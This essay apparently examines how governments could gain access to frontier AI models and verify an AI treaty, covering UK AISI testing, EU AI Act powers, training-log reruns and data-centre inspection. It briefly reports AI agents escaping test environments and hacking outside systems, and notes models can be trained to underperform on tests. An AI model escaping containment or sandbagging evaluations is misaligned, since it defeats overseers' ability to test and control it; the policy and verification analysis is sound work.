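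UK AISI published its account in August and paused its riskiest hacking tests. It promised to tighten controls on internet access, monitor tests as they run, and review how it designs them. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that it had made these changes and could resume most of its evaluations that week. For about two months, UK AISI's own decision limited what it could test, although it did not stop testing altogether.

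Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving UK AISI access to it, although it had given access to similar American organisations. ITPro said this was the first Anthropic model that the institute had not tested before release, but Anthropic had also released Claude 3 without such a test in 2024. Anthropic did not explain its decision to ITPro. The Cabinet Office replied that UK AISI was still working with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that British officials privately feared that the US government alone would end up reviewing frontier models.

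On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) and *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) both attribute the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

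An unnamed senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, unless American agencies had finished testing that model first. It is also unclear whether the policy explains the decision on Mythos 5.1. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request, and Anthropic said in its announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones.

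Once Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models were public, UK AISI could query them as any customer could, with the same filters and query caps. It had no public version of Mythos 5.1 to query, because Anthropic had offered that model only to a set of American organisations.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that UK AISI would again test models before release. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). He was still "very confident" that UK AISI would be able to test the latest models.

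Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count 17 days between the report of the White House's request and the restoration of access. The interruption was short, but a request was enough to cause it, and UK AISI had no legal means of objecting.

### Whether Britain will legislate

UK AISI cannot compel a company to share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that changing this would take legislation. Narayan has defended the voluntary system. eWEEK reports that on 8 July 2026 he told Parliament that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach, and that UK AISI already had early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Six months earlier he had declined to tell Parliament which models the institute had received, citing "commercial and security sensitivities", according to Parallel Parliament.

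His evidence in July was a reasonable argument for waiting. Less than two months later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without UK AISI's involvement. In October, UK AISI still wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and preferred to help industry develop good practice that could later inform formal standards.

A British law would have to define "model". eWEEK points out that the definition could cover the underlying model alone or the whole agent, including its tools, passwords and network access. The hacking incidents are a good reason to include the agent, because a model with no internet connection could not have contacted a software maintainer. But agents change whenever a company adds a tool, and a law that required a new test each time would soon overwhelm the testers.

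Britain could enforce such a law by making testing a condition of selling a model in the country, but this would put no pressure on a company that launches a model only in the United States, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. And if the US government forbade an American company to hand over a model, the company would have to break one country's law or leave the British market.

### What the European Union can demand

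The European Union comes closer to having a legal right of access. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as GPT-5, which can do many different tasks. Under Article 91, it can request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 allows its AI Office to evaluate a model if that information isn't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of serious harm on a large scale.

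To evaluate a model, the Commission can request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording seems broad enough to cover fine-tuning or access to a model's activations. No published testing agreement promises access to source code, which is a form of outside-the-box access. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Under Article 93, it can then ask the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

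Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company for withholding access to a model or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could have to pay €1.5 billion. A company that lies to UK AISI risks damaging its reputation and its relationship with the institute, but it breaks no testing law.

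These powers are still weaker than an inspector's. The Commission can request access and punish a refusal, but the developer decides whether to open the interface and which model to connect to it. Articles 91 to 93 also include no right to enter a building, which matters for inspecting data centres.

#### The Code of Practice

The Act's Code of Practice sets out in more detail what developers should give outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they are meeting their obligations under the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, evaluators should receive adequate access, information, time and other resources, such as computing budgets and engineering support. The summary's examples of access include activations, gradients, log-probabilities, the chain of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, while its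 examples of information include relevant training data and past test results.

That list goes well beyond the access companies have reported giving, since none of the companies in the institute's surveys reported access to internals. But the items on it are only examples, and Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code does not say what "appropriate" access means in practice. It may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative. A company could therefore argue that black-box access is appropriate because everybody else provides it.

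The Code also exempts a signatory from using outside evaluators if its model is already proven to be comparably safe, or if the signatory cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. The first exemption makes sense for a minor update, but under a treaty it would let the inspected party argue that its new model was too similar to an old one to need testing.

#### How far the Commission has gone

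The Commission had made little use of its new powers by early December 2026, and its reported steps fell well short of testing a model against its developer's wishes. In October, The Next Web relayed a Euronews report that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

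The Next Web reports that some lawyers argue the Act does not cover these incidents because it exempts research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The exemption appears to apply if a company was testing an unreleased model when the model attacked an outsider.

The Commission could reply in several ways based on the Act's text. One is that the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an attack on another company's servers happens in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial outside a laboratory or simulated environment, carried out to gather data about a system in its intended use. A company whose model escaped from a simulated environment can say that it never meant to run such a trial.

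Article 55 may be a better reply. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may arise from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models. It would be odd to require a company to manage the risks of development and then exempt everything it does during development. Some of the incidents may also involve models already on the market when the tests took place, and the exemption would not apply to those incidents.

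If the lawyers are right, the strongest power of access in any current law begins only when a model goes on sale, which is the same gap as in the voluntary agreements. That would let any developer use a dangerous model internally for months before the Commission could ask to test it.

The Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that offer models in the EU, so it crosses borders in a way that a testing agreement cannot. But a company can keep a model outside the Act by not offering it there. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which are among those that rival states would most want to check.

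### Goodwill or compulsion

Supporters of the voluntary system can cite the more than 30 models tested, and UK AISI says it has kept its access because its evaluations are "rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real‑world risk". On this view, companies cooperate because they learn something useful. Charnock and colleagues also note that companies often accept outside assessments that no law requires, which suggests they see benefits as well as drawbacks.

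Voluntary testing can be fast as well. OpenAI took no more than one business day to fix the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. The European procedure is deliberately slower. A request under Article 92 must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and the AI Office must consult a board of national representatives before it evaluates a model. Those steps protect companies from arbitrary demands, but a model could be in public use by the time they are complete.

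The best argument for relying on goodwill is probably that company staff will be more candid. In 2025, Anthropic told the institutes about known weaknesses in its safeguards and set up daily communication with its staff. A legal request has to specify the information required, and a cautious lawyer will supply only that. An engineer who wants the test to work may mention a problem that the tester would not have known to ask about. If governments turned every test into a possible legal case, companies might tell their engineers to stop volunteering information.

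But candour helps only if the company grants access. UK AISI missed Claude 3 in 2024 and Mythos 5.1 in 2026, and in September 2026 a request from a third party threatened its access to two companies at once. In all these cases, the tester and the developer came from friendly countries. Companies also choose which models to offer, and a company with something to hide has the most reason to decline.

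Depending on a company's goodwill for access to its next model might also make an institute reluctant to embarrass that company. There is little public sign that UK AISI has softened its findings for this reason, and its report on the July incident was embarrassing for Anthropic, OpenAI and the institute itself. OpenAI's review of its procedures for outside testing, which CyberScoop reported, may be a sensible precaution, but an institute with no right of access can't know in advance whether such a review will reduce its access.

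Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that UK AISI should rely less on early access and develop other work. They suggest verification as one research programme, partly because Britain is not one of the two AI superpowers and could act as an honest broker. That role would suit UK AISI well, but it would need the right to test models from both superpowers, and it currently has that right for neither.

Governments could keep their informal, voluntary arrangements with AI companies and hold a legal right to access in reserve for any company that refuses. This would preserve most of the companies' candour. The approach works less well between rival states, which share little openly in the first place.

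### The right that an inspector would need

A treaty would have to bind governments as well as companies, because a government could stop a company from keeping a promise to give access. In 2026, a willing American company could help UK AISI only if the US government did not object. The EU's power to fine companies does not solve this, because the US could prohibit a company from complying and leave it to pay the fine. Each party to a treaty would therefore have to promise that its export controls and secrecy laws would not block inspectors, and order its developers to admit them.

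The right would also need to guarantee inspectors a fixed amount of time. Suppose they had 20 business days from the date the developer stopped changing a model. A hold like the one from 24 September to 11 October 2026 would use up 12 of them. The count would have to pause during any delay, and the party could not release the model until the inspectors had received all 20 days.

The American request had an understandable purpose. A state that learns of a new hacking model wants to protect its own networks before anyone else, especially a rival, examines the model. A treaty could allow for this by giving the home state a short head start with a fixed end date, but a dishonest party could use that time to weaken the model before inspectors saw it.

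Inspectors would need to know the consequences of a refusal. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, outsiders could only guess at the reason. If a treaty set a deadline for access and treated any refusal after it as a breach, the other parties would not have to prove what the refusing party was hiding. Automatic consequences would also discourage a party from gradually refusing more access to test what the others would tolerate.

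In return for access, the inspectors would have to run their tests securely. A party could reasonably suspend a test if the inspectors' systems had just let a model attack members of the public, and a hostile party could use a minor accident as an excuse to do the same. The treaty would need agreed security standards for testing and a second team that could take over if the first had to stop. Otherwise, an inspectorate that paused its riskiest tests for two months, as UK AISI did, would either hold up every release or let models through without those tests.

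For rules on development or internal use, the legal right to access would have to begin before release, at the latest when a training run passed the size set in the treaty. Inspectors could then ask for snapshots of the model during training, but only if they knew the run existed.

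## Training logs, code and data

Two models can score the same on every test even if one took five times as much computation to train, because better data and methods can make up for less computation. A developer can also train a model to score below its actual ability. So no test of a finished model shows how its developer trained it. To check the illustrative treaty's ban on undeclared training runs above a set number of FLOP, inspectors would need the training log, the code and the data.

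*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that each declared use of AI chips was what the party claimed, and that there were no undeclared uses. Training records help most with checking declared uses.

### Counting the operations

During training, a model first predicts each token (the forward pass), which takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight. The training program then works out how to change each weight (the backward pass). This takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, according to Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Together the two passes take about six operations per weight per token, so for *N* weights and *D* tokens the total is

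*C* ≈ 6*ND*

For a model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data, this gives 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the treaty's threshold were 10²⁵, the figure in the EU's AI Act, the developer would have to declare the run. But the weights don't reveal how many tokens the model was trained on, so a dishonest developer could claim to have stopped after 4 trillion, which would lower the estimate to 9.6 × 10²⁴.

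The treaty would also have to define *N*, because a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights to process each token. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that this raises the question of which computation should count. If only 40 billion of the 400 billion weights processed each token, training on the same data would take 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the run would fall below the threshold.

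### Checking a declared run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way for governments to check each other's large training runs. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed and tested part of this proposal, a procedure they call proof of training data. A developer can use it to convince an inspector that certain data produced a certain set of weights.

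The inspector could simply repeat the whole run. But a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers put together, so the inspector repeats only small parts. Combined, the two proposals work roughly like this:

1. Before training, the developer fixes the settings, code and data and gives the inspector a hash of each. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes completely if one bit of the original changes. The inspector can't read the data from it but can tell later if the developer has swapped them.
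2. The developer generates the model's random starting weights and the order of the data from a seed number, which a public formula derives from the hash of the data.
3. During training, the developer regularly saves a snapshot and hands over its hash. Each snapshot includes the state of the optimiser, the part of the training program that decides how far to move each weight.
4. At random moments, each chip records a hash of the part of the model in its own memory. The developer later has to produce a log that accounts for it, which ties the log to what the chips actually did.
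5. Once the developer has handed over all the hashes, the inspector picks segments of the run at random. A segment is the stretch between one snapshot and the next.
6. On a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, the inspector loads the snapshot at the start of each chosen segment, trains on the declared data and compares the result with the developer's next snapshot.
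7. If the segments match, programs on the same cluster read the log and check it against the treaty, so the inspector never has to see the data.

Step 5 has to come after the hashes, because a developer who knew which segments the inspector would pick could cheat in the others. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) suggests choosing the segments with a random number that a public service publishes after the developer has sealed the log.

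Reruns don't always match exactly, so Choi and colleagues compare the mismatch with the distance that the weights moved. Suppose that a segment starts at weights *W*₀, the developer's snapshot at the end is *W*₁ and the inspector's rerun ends at *W*₂. Then

error = |*W*₂ − *W*₁| ÷ ½(|*W*₂ − *W*₀| + |*W*₁ − *W*₀|)

If both versions moved 10 units from the start and ended 0.1 units apart, the error is 1 per cent. The inspector rejects the segment if the error is larger than honest reruns would produce.

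#### How many segments to rerun

If a share *s* of the segments is false, the chance that *k* random checks catch at least one is

1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ

With 5 per cent of segments false and 60 checks, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) found in *SciCheck* that detection rates in their experiments roughly matched the formula. The formula doesn't depend on the total number of segments, so 60 checks work about as well on a run of 100,000 segments as on a run of 1,000.

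If one segment in 1,000 is false, 60 checks have about a 6 per cent chance of finding a false one, and raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 3,000 checks. This would be a serious weakness in a treaty that banned certain training data, since a few segments may be enough to teach a model something forbidden. It matters less for a limit on FLOP, because a developer who wants to hide half of a run's computation must either falsify much of the log or fit the hidden training into a few segments, where the weights would change by a suspiciously large amount.

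Shorter segments take less computation to check. If the developer of the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP model saved 1,000 snapshots, rerunning 60 segments would take 6 per cent of the original computation, about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Shavit gives the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip as 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 1,000 of these chips at full speed would need 25 days. With 10,000 snapshots, the same chips could rerun 60 segments in two and a half days, but the developer would have to store ten times as much data. Each snapshot takes 4.8 terabytes at 12 bytes per weight (four for the weight and eight for two running averages that a common optimiser keeps), so 10,000 take 48 petabytes.

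Nguyen and colleagues reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17 by drawing segments after each pass through the data and letting the developer delete the rest. But a developer who knows how many checks the inspector has planned can count them and start cheating after the last one.

### When honest reruns disagree

Computers round numbers, so the order in which a chip adds them can change the answer. On a machine that keeps three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. *OVIG* (2026) lists the order of additions, different chips and different low-level software among the reasons an honest developer and an honest inspector can get slightly different weights. The differences grow over many steps.

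The inspector therefore has to allow some tolerance, which a cheating developer can exploit. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a backdoor that needed only tiny changes to the weights. They also note that the inspector needs hardware that can repeat the developer's training segments, which could be hard to get if the developer uses proprietary chips. An inspectorate covering rival states with different chips would probably need a trusted cluster for each kind of chip.

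Engineers can remove the differences by forcing every operation to happen in a fixed order. Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights and matched every bit. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged, which takes much less computation than training a model from scratch. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model of about one billion weights whose full pretraining anyone can recheck, step by step, on ordinary processors, Nvidia chips or Apple chips. The model's developers published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a snapshot for every 100 steps.

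*OPEN-1B*'s core calculations ran several times slower than standard software, and partly for this reason its developers used about a tenth as much data as a comparable open model. Frontier developers are unlikely to accept such a slowdown. Shavit thought even the difference between a 1 per cent and a 20 per cent overhead would affect whether they complied.

The system in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) brought training time with checks down to at most 1.19 times normal, on models of up to 2 billion weights. It rechecks a random 1 per cent of updates during training and signs a record of each step. It caught almost every change to the data large enough to poison a model. But the signing program runs on the developer's own computers, and the practical version relies on the developer being unable to forge or alter it. That may be a fair assumption for a university laboratory, but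 it is much harder to justify for a state with its own code-breaking agency.

### Invented records and hidden beginnings

A developer could also invent snapshots and hope that the inspector doesn't rerun the segments they affect. Choi and colleagues found a test that covers every segment. A model briefly memorises the text it has just trained on, so the snapshot taken straight afterwards predicts that text unusually well. They saw this in GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and in the published Pythia models, where the effect was clearer in a model with a billion weights than in one with 70 million. An inspector can check for this effect by testing the nearby snapshots on 1 per cent of each segment's text, which takes about 1.3 per cent of the compute used in the original run.

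This test exposed snapshots that Choi and colleagues had faked by blending the weights of two real ones. It did not expose undeclared data, because an inspector can't test text they don't know about. When the researchers secretly added 50 per cent more ordinary text to one segment, or 5 per cent of computer code, the memory test did not detect either addition. However, the weights had changed more than usual, and rerunning the segment revealed the addition. A modest addition to a few segments would probably still go undetected, although it would add little to the FLOP total.

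Summary statistics are much easier to fake than snapshots. Nguyen and colleagues had developers report figures for each training step, such as the size of the gradient, and looked for cheating using only these figures. They detected some forms of tampering, but none of their statistical detectors could distinguish an honest run from a fabricated one that reused genuine figures, which required rerunning segments of the training. Their full system also rejected up to 4.4 per cent of honest runs, so a treaty would need a second check before anyone made an accusation. The models tested were tiny, with at most 500,000 weights.

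Xia and colleagues used similar figures to decide which steps to rerun. Compared with choosing steps at random, this cut audit time by 49 and 67 per cent in two tests where the cheat had changed the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step). When the cheat skipped updates instead, the figures looked normal and the audit took 38 per cent longer than with random choice. Inspectors should therefore still choose some steps at random, because the developer's own figures can mislead them.

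Under a FLOP limit, a developer would gain most by lying about where the run began. It could train a model for 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, declare the result to be the random starting point of a new run, and log only the last 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An inspector who reran any segment of that log would find that it matched. The starting weights therefore have to come from a seed, so that the inspector can regenerate them. A developer who already has a trained model can't work backwards to a seed that produces it. Tying the seed to the data also stops the developer from crafting a false dataset that leads to the right weights, because changing one bit of the data reshuffles all of it.

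A cheat could instead start honestly and switch to a different, secretly trained model halfway through. Choi and colleagues simulated this too. The weights changed abruptly at the switch, and the later snapshots showed no memorization of the training text from before it.

Developers often have good reasons to start training from an existing model. The inspector then also needs the log of that model, and of any earlier model it was built on, back to one trained from random weights. Otherwise, as Shavit warns, a developer could report one long run as several short ones. But a company may build on a model that someone else published without a log. The treaty would then need either an agreed estimate of that model's training FLOP or a ban on using it.

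None of these tests has been proven unbeatable. Choi and colleagues call theirs an opening proposal, and in 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed detecting data and code designed to fool a rerun as an open problem. Shavit suggests that inspectors keep some tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. The developer would then have to commit to a log without knowing how inspectors would examine it, so even an imperfect test could deter cheating.

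### Distillation and reinforcement learning

An accurate log can still leave out most of the computation behind a model. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on text written by a stronger "teacher". Suppose the 400-billion-weight model writes 2 trillion tokens and a 70-billion-weight student trains on them.

| Work | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
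| Writing the text (forward passes only) | 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹²) | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Training the student | 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) | 8.4 × 10²³ |

The student model's log correctly shows 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the 10²⁵ threshold, although the student may have gained much of the teacher's ability. Rerunning segments of the training would confirm that figure but would not measure how much ability the student gained from the teacher.

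If the teacher belongs to the same party, inspectors can ask for its log and rerun some of the text generation. (Baker and colleagues include a model's outputs among the things inspectors should check.) If the party collected the text from a foreign company's public service, its own chips didn't generate the text and it has no log of the process. The treaty could count the teacher's FLOP towards the student's total, but AI-written text is now so widespread on the internet that almost every new model would inherit some FLOP from many teachers. A rule limited to text that a developer deliberately gathered from another model would be more workable, though inspectors would have to establish where each dataset came from.

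Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem. The model generates many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. If the 400-billion-weight model generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on a tenth of them, generating them takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training takes 2.4 × 10²⁴. The total of 1.04 × 10²⁵ is just over the threshold, but applying 6*ND* to the training tokens counts only the training compute. A treaty would have to count the compute used to generate all the attempts, including the discarded ones.

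The developer also can't commit to this data in advance, because the model hasn't written it yet. Shavit saw no obvious way round this, and Choi and colleagues say that their method doesn't apply to reinforcement learning. Their method works when data arrives in large batches, each fixed before the model trains on it. But in reinforcement learning the developer knows the current weights while producing the next batch, and could slip in text designed to push those weights in a chosen direction. To rule this out, inspectors would have to rerun the text generation as well as the training. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the developer would have to log the random numbers and make the generation exactly repeatable. Baker and colleagues outline ways to do this.

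### Runs that nobody declared

A party that breaks the treaty on a large scale will probably not keep a log for inspectors to check, so inspectors would have to show that its chips had no time for an undeclared training run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this compute accounting. Each data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors confirm the entries, partly by rerunning some of the work. They then add up the chip hours that the confirmed entries don't cover.

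Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and inspectors confirm 6.9 million of those hours. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, the 300,000 unconfirmed hours are enough for about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is well under the threshold, but ten data centres working together could exceed it in a month. Scher and Thiergart regard training spread over many sites as a serious weak point, because groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could share one large run.

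As another check, Shavit proposed that every chip occasionally save a hash of the model in its memory, so that inspectors could examine chips at random and ask for the log behind each hash. He estimated that inspectors would need to examine 232,000 of 10 million chips a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end. That would take about 232 inspectors, each examining 1,000 chips a year. The estimate assumes that the chips have the necessary security features and that the inspectors know about all of them, including any at undeclared sites.

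#### Recognising training from outside

Several experiments in 2026 tested whether inspectors could recognise training without seeing code or data. Rahman and Tajdari used readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature, power and memory use. Over 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, their program distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the other work. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest kinds of disguised training when the program had not seen that disguise before. The method also requires chips that can stop their owner from faking the readings.

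An inspector's own sensor avoids that last problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. They then disguised training in four ways and caught three of them at least 99 per cent of the time. They caught the fourth, which hid small LoRA updates among ordinary use, less often (95 per cent confidence interval 48 to 88 per cent). Adding a rule that detects the brief dip in power when the weights change raised that rate to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, which would matter to a party trying to finish a large run quickly.

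Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reversed the approach by recording what permitted work looked like on one chip and flagging anything different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, though one alarm is too few to establish a rate. A real training run would set off alarms on thousands of chips at once, which should make it easier to distinguish from false alarms.

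The monitor's weak point is the inspector's recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor will treat training as permitted, with no sign that anything is wrong. Adding 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 used to set the alarm level made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely. Reinforcement learning could cause a similar problem even if the operator is honest, because a model writing attempts for its own training may look much like one answering customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the line between training and use may stop being a reliable basis for rules.

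Recognising the type of work also doesn't show how much of it took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computation a perfect power meter could not rule out. The energy per operation depends on the format of the numbers, the data and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator can therefore do the declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for other work. In the worst case, this hidden work could equal 1.16 times the chip's whole declared capacity. With a schedule based on their measurements of Nvidia A100 chips, it was at least 0.41 times that capacity.

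The bound fell to 0.059 when inspectors could also rerun the declared work under the same operating conditions and the operator accepted the strictest other limits. This large improvement is a good argument for combining records with sensors. But 100,000 A100s, at 312 trillion operations per second each, can perform about 9.8 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, and 5.9 per cent of that is 5.8 × 10²⁵, more than the whole 400-billion-weight run. Although the bound is deliberately cautious and a real cheat might manage much less, a treaty with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP could not rely on these two methods alone for a site of that size.

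### What governments have received

No company is publicly known to have given the testing institutes anything similar to these records. OpenAI's and Anthropic's itemised accounts from September 2025 list documents about safeguards, known vulnerabilities and content rules, but no training logs, training code or training datasets.

| Record | What an inspector would use it for | Closest access on the public record |
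|---|---|---|
| A series of snapshots with optimiser states | Rerunning segments | Queries to single snapshots, such as the early version of o1 |
| Training data in order | Repeating each step and counting tokens | Google DeepMind's promise to share unspecified "data" with UK AISI |
| Training code, settings and seeds | Rebuilding the run and its random start | Design details of safeguards |
| A register of chip use | Showing that no run is missing | None |

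The New York Times reported that UK AISI's researchers still lacked information in 2026 about how the top models are trained, and the open question in their Mythos 5 investigation confirms this. Google DeepMind's December 2025 promise could cover training data, but it could equally mean test results or product usage figures.

Less is known about CAISI. The US government has not published the terms of its agreements, and some of the testing is classified, so CAISI could have seen training records without the public knowing. The European Commission can request source code and documentation but had made little use of its powers by early December 2026. A lack of public reports of access is weak evidence that there was none because, as Brundage and colleagues note, developers can influence both the scope of an outside assessment and what the assessor publishes. They recommend that auditors see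 training processes and the allocation of computing power. Access to information about that allocation would be a start on a register of chip use.

A government institute could rehearse the whole check now, without waiting for the companies, because *OPEN-1B*'s data, code and snapshots are public. As part of the rehearsal, one team could try to fool another. *OPEN-1B*'s training run was on the order of 10,000 times smaller than the 400-billion-weight example, and nobody has yet published a rehearsal on a frontier model.

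## Access to data centres and chips

A training log can be accurate but incomplete. Suppose a party to a treaty owns 100,000 AI chips and keeps an accurate log for 60,000 of them. Inspectors could rerun any segment of the logged training and get matching results, even if the party had used the other 40,000 chips to train a forbidden model at an undeclared site. Inspectors need physical checks to find out whether the log covers every chip.

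Baker and colleagues divide the places where a party could hide undeclared work into data centres it has declared and data centres it hasn't. A party that cheats will choose whichever gives it the lower chance of being caught. If inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of catching hidden work at a declared site but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden site, the party will build a hidden site. The overall chance of detection is then about 20 per cent, and better monitoring of declared sites would not raise it.

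### Counting chips at a declared site

Inspectors can start by counting the chips in the data centre's racks, comparing them with the party's list and setting up cameras to make sure that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start doing this immediately, because it requires permission to enter but no new technology. Inspectors can check a random sample instead of every chip. If 1 per cent of the listed chips are missing, checking 300 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

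Counting the chips at a data centre shows that the declared chips exist and were there that day. A party to the treaty could cheat by moving the same chips between two sites or filling racks with cheap chips that carry copied serial numbers. Inspectors could respond by visiting both sites on the same day and testing a random sample of the chips.

Inspectors could also miss a room that nobody shows them. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors compare a building with its plans and visit during construction. In a half-finished data centre, inspectors can still see where the power cables and cooling pipes go. If the building has cooling for twice as many chips as the party declared, they can ask why. This works less well for buildings finished before the treaty, and a party could add a room later.

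Between visits, inspectors would rely on cameras and seals. A broken seal shows that someone opened a server, and a camera can show who. Someone trying to cheat might feed old footage to the camera or replace the seal with a good copy. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya doubts that seals alone will ever be fully secure against a highly capable state. Under Cankaya's plan, inspectors would continuously monitor who enters the building, which devices they touch, the cables of the monitoring equipment and the outer perimeter. They would check the seals and sensors only occasionally, at random.

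Some of this access could be remote. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes live video tours in which the auditor tells the person holding the camera where to go next, which makes it harder to prepare a convincing fake. The tours are meant to check that exported chips are where the buyer said they would be, but the paper also recommends export checks as a trial for treaty monitoring. A remote auditor is still easier to fool than one on site, who can check unmarked rooms in person.

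### Watching what the chips do

Once inspectors know which chips are in a building, they need to know what those chips are computing. One way to find out is to copy the data passing through the cables with devices called network taps. Taps between individual chips would reveal the most, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange results. But Baker and colleagues point out that engineers would have to redesign some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre to install these taps.

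Taps on the building's outside links are easier to install. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device for sites with 100,000 chips or more. It works roughly like this:

1. All data entering or leaving the data centre passes through the device.
2. The device rewrites the parts of each message where somebody could hide information, such as spare bytes and the exact timing. Where it needs random numbers, the two sides generate them together so that neither can choose them.
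3. It sends the inspectors a hash of the contents, but not the contents themselves. A passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fibre, gives the data centre's owner a copy of everything the inspectors receive.
4. The owner stores the original data. Inspectors later pick hashes at random, and the owner has to submit the matching data to a secure facility that replays the work.

The device is meant to stop the results of a hidden training run from leaving the building through the cables. It doesn't prevent the run itself, or stop someone from carrying the results out. A model with 400 billion weights takes up 800 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on a drive that a technician could carry in a pocket. Guards therefore have to control the doors, a problem Cankaya and colleagues leave to others.

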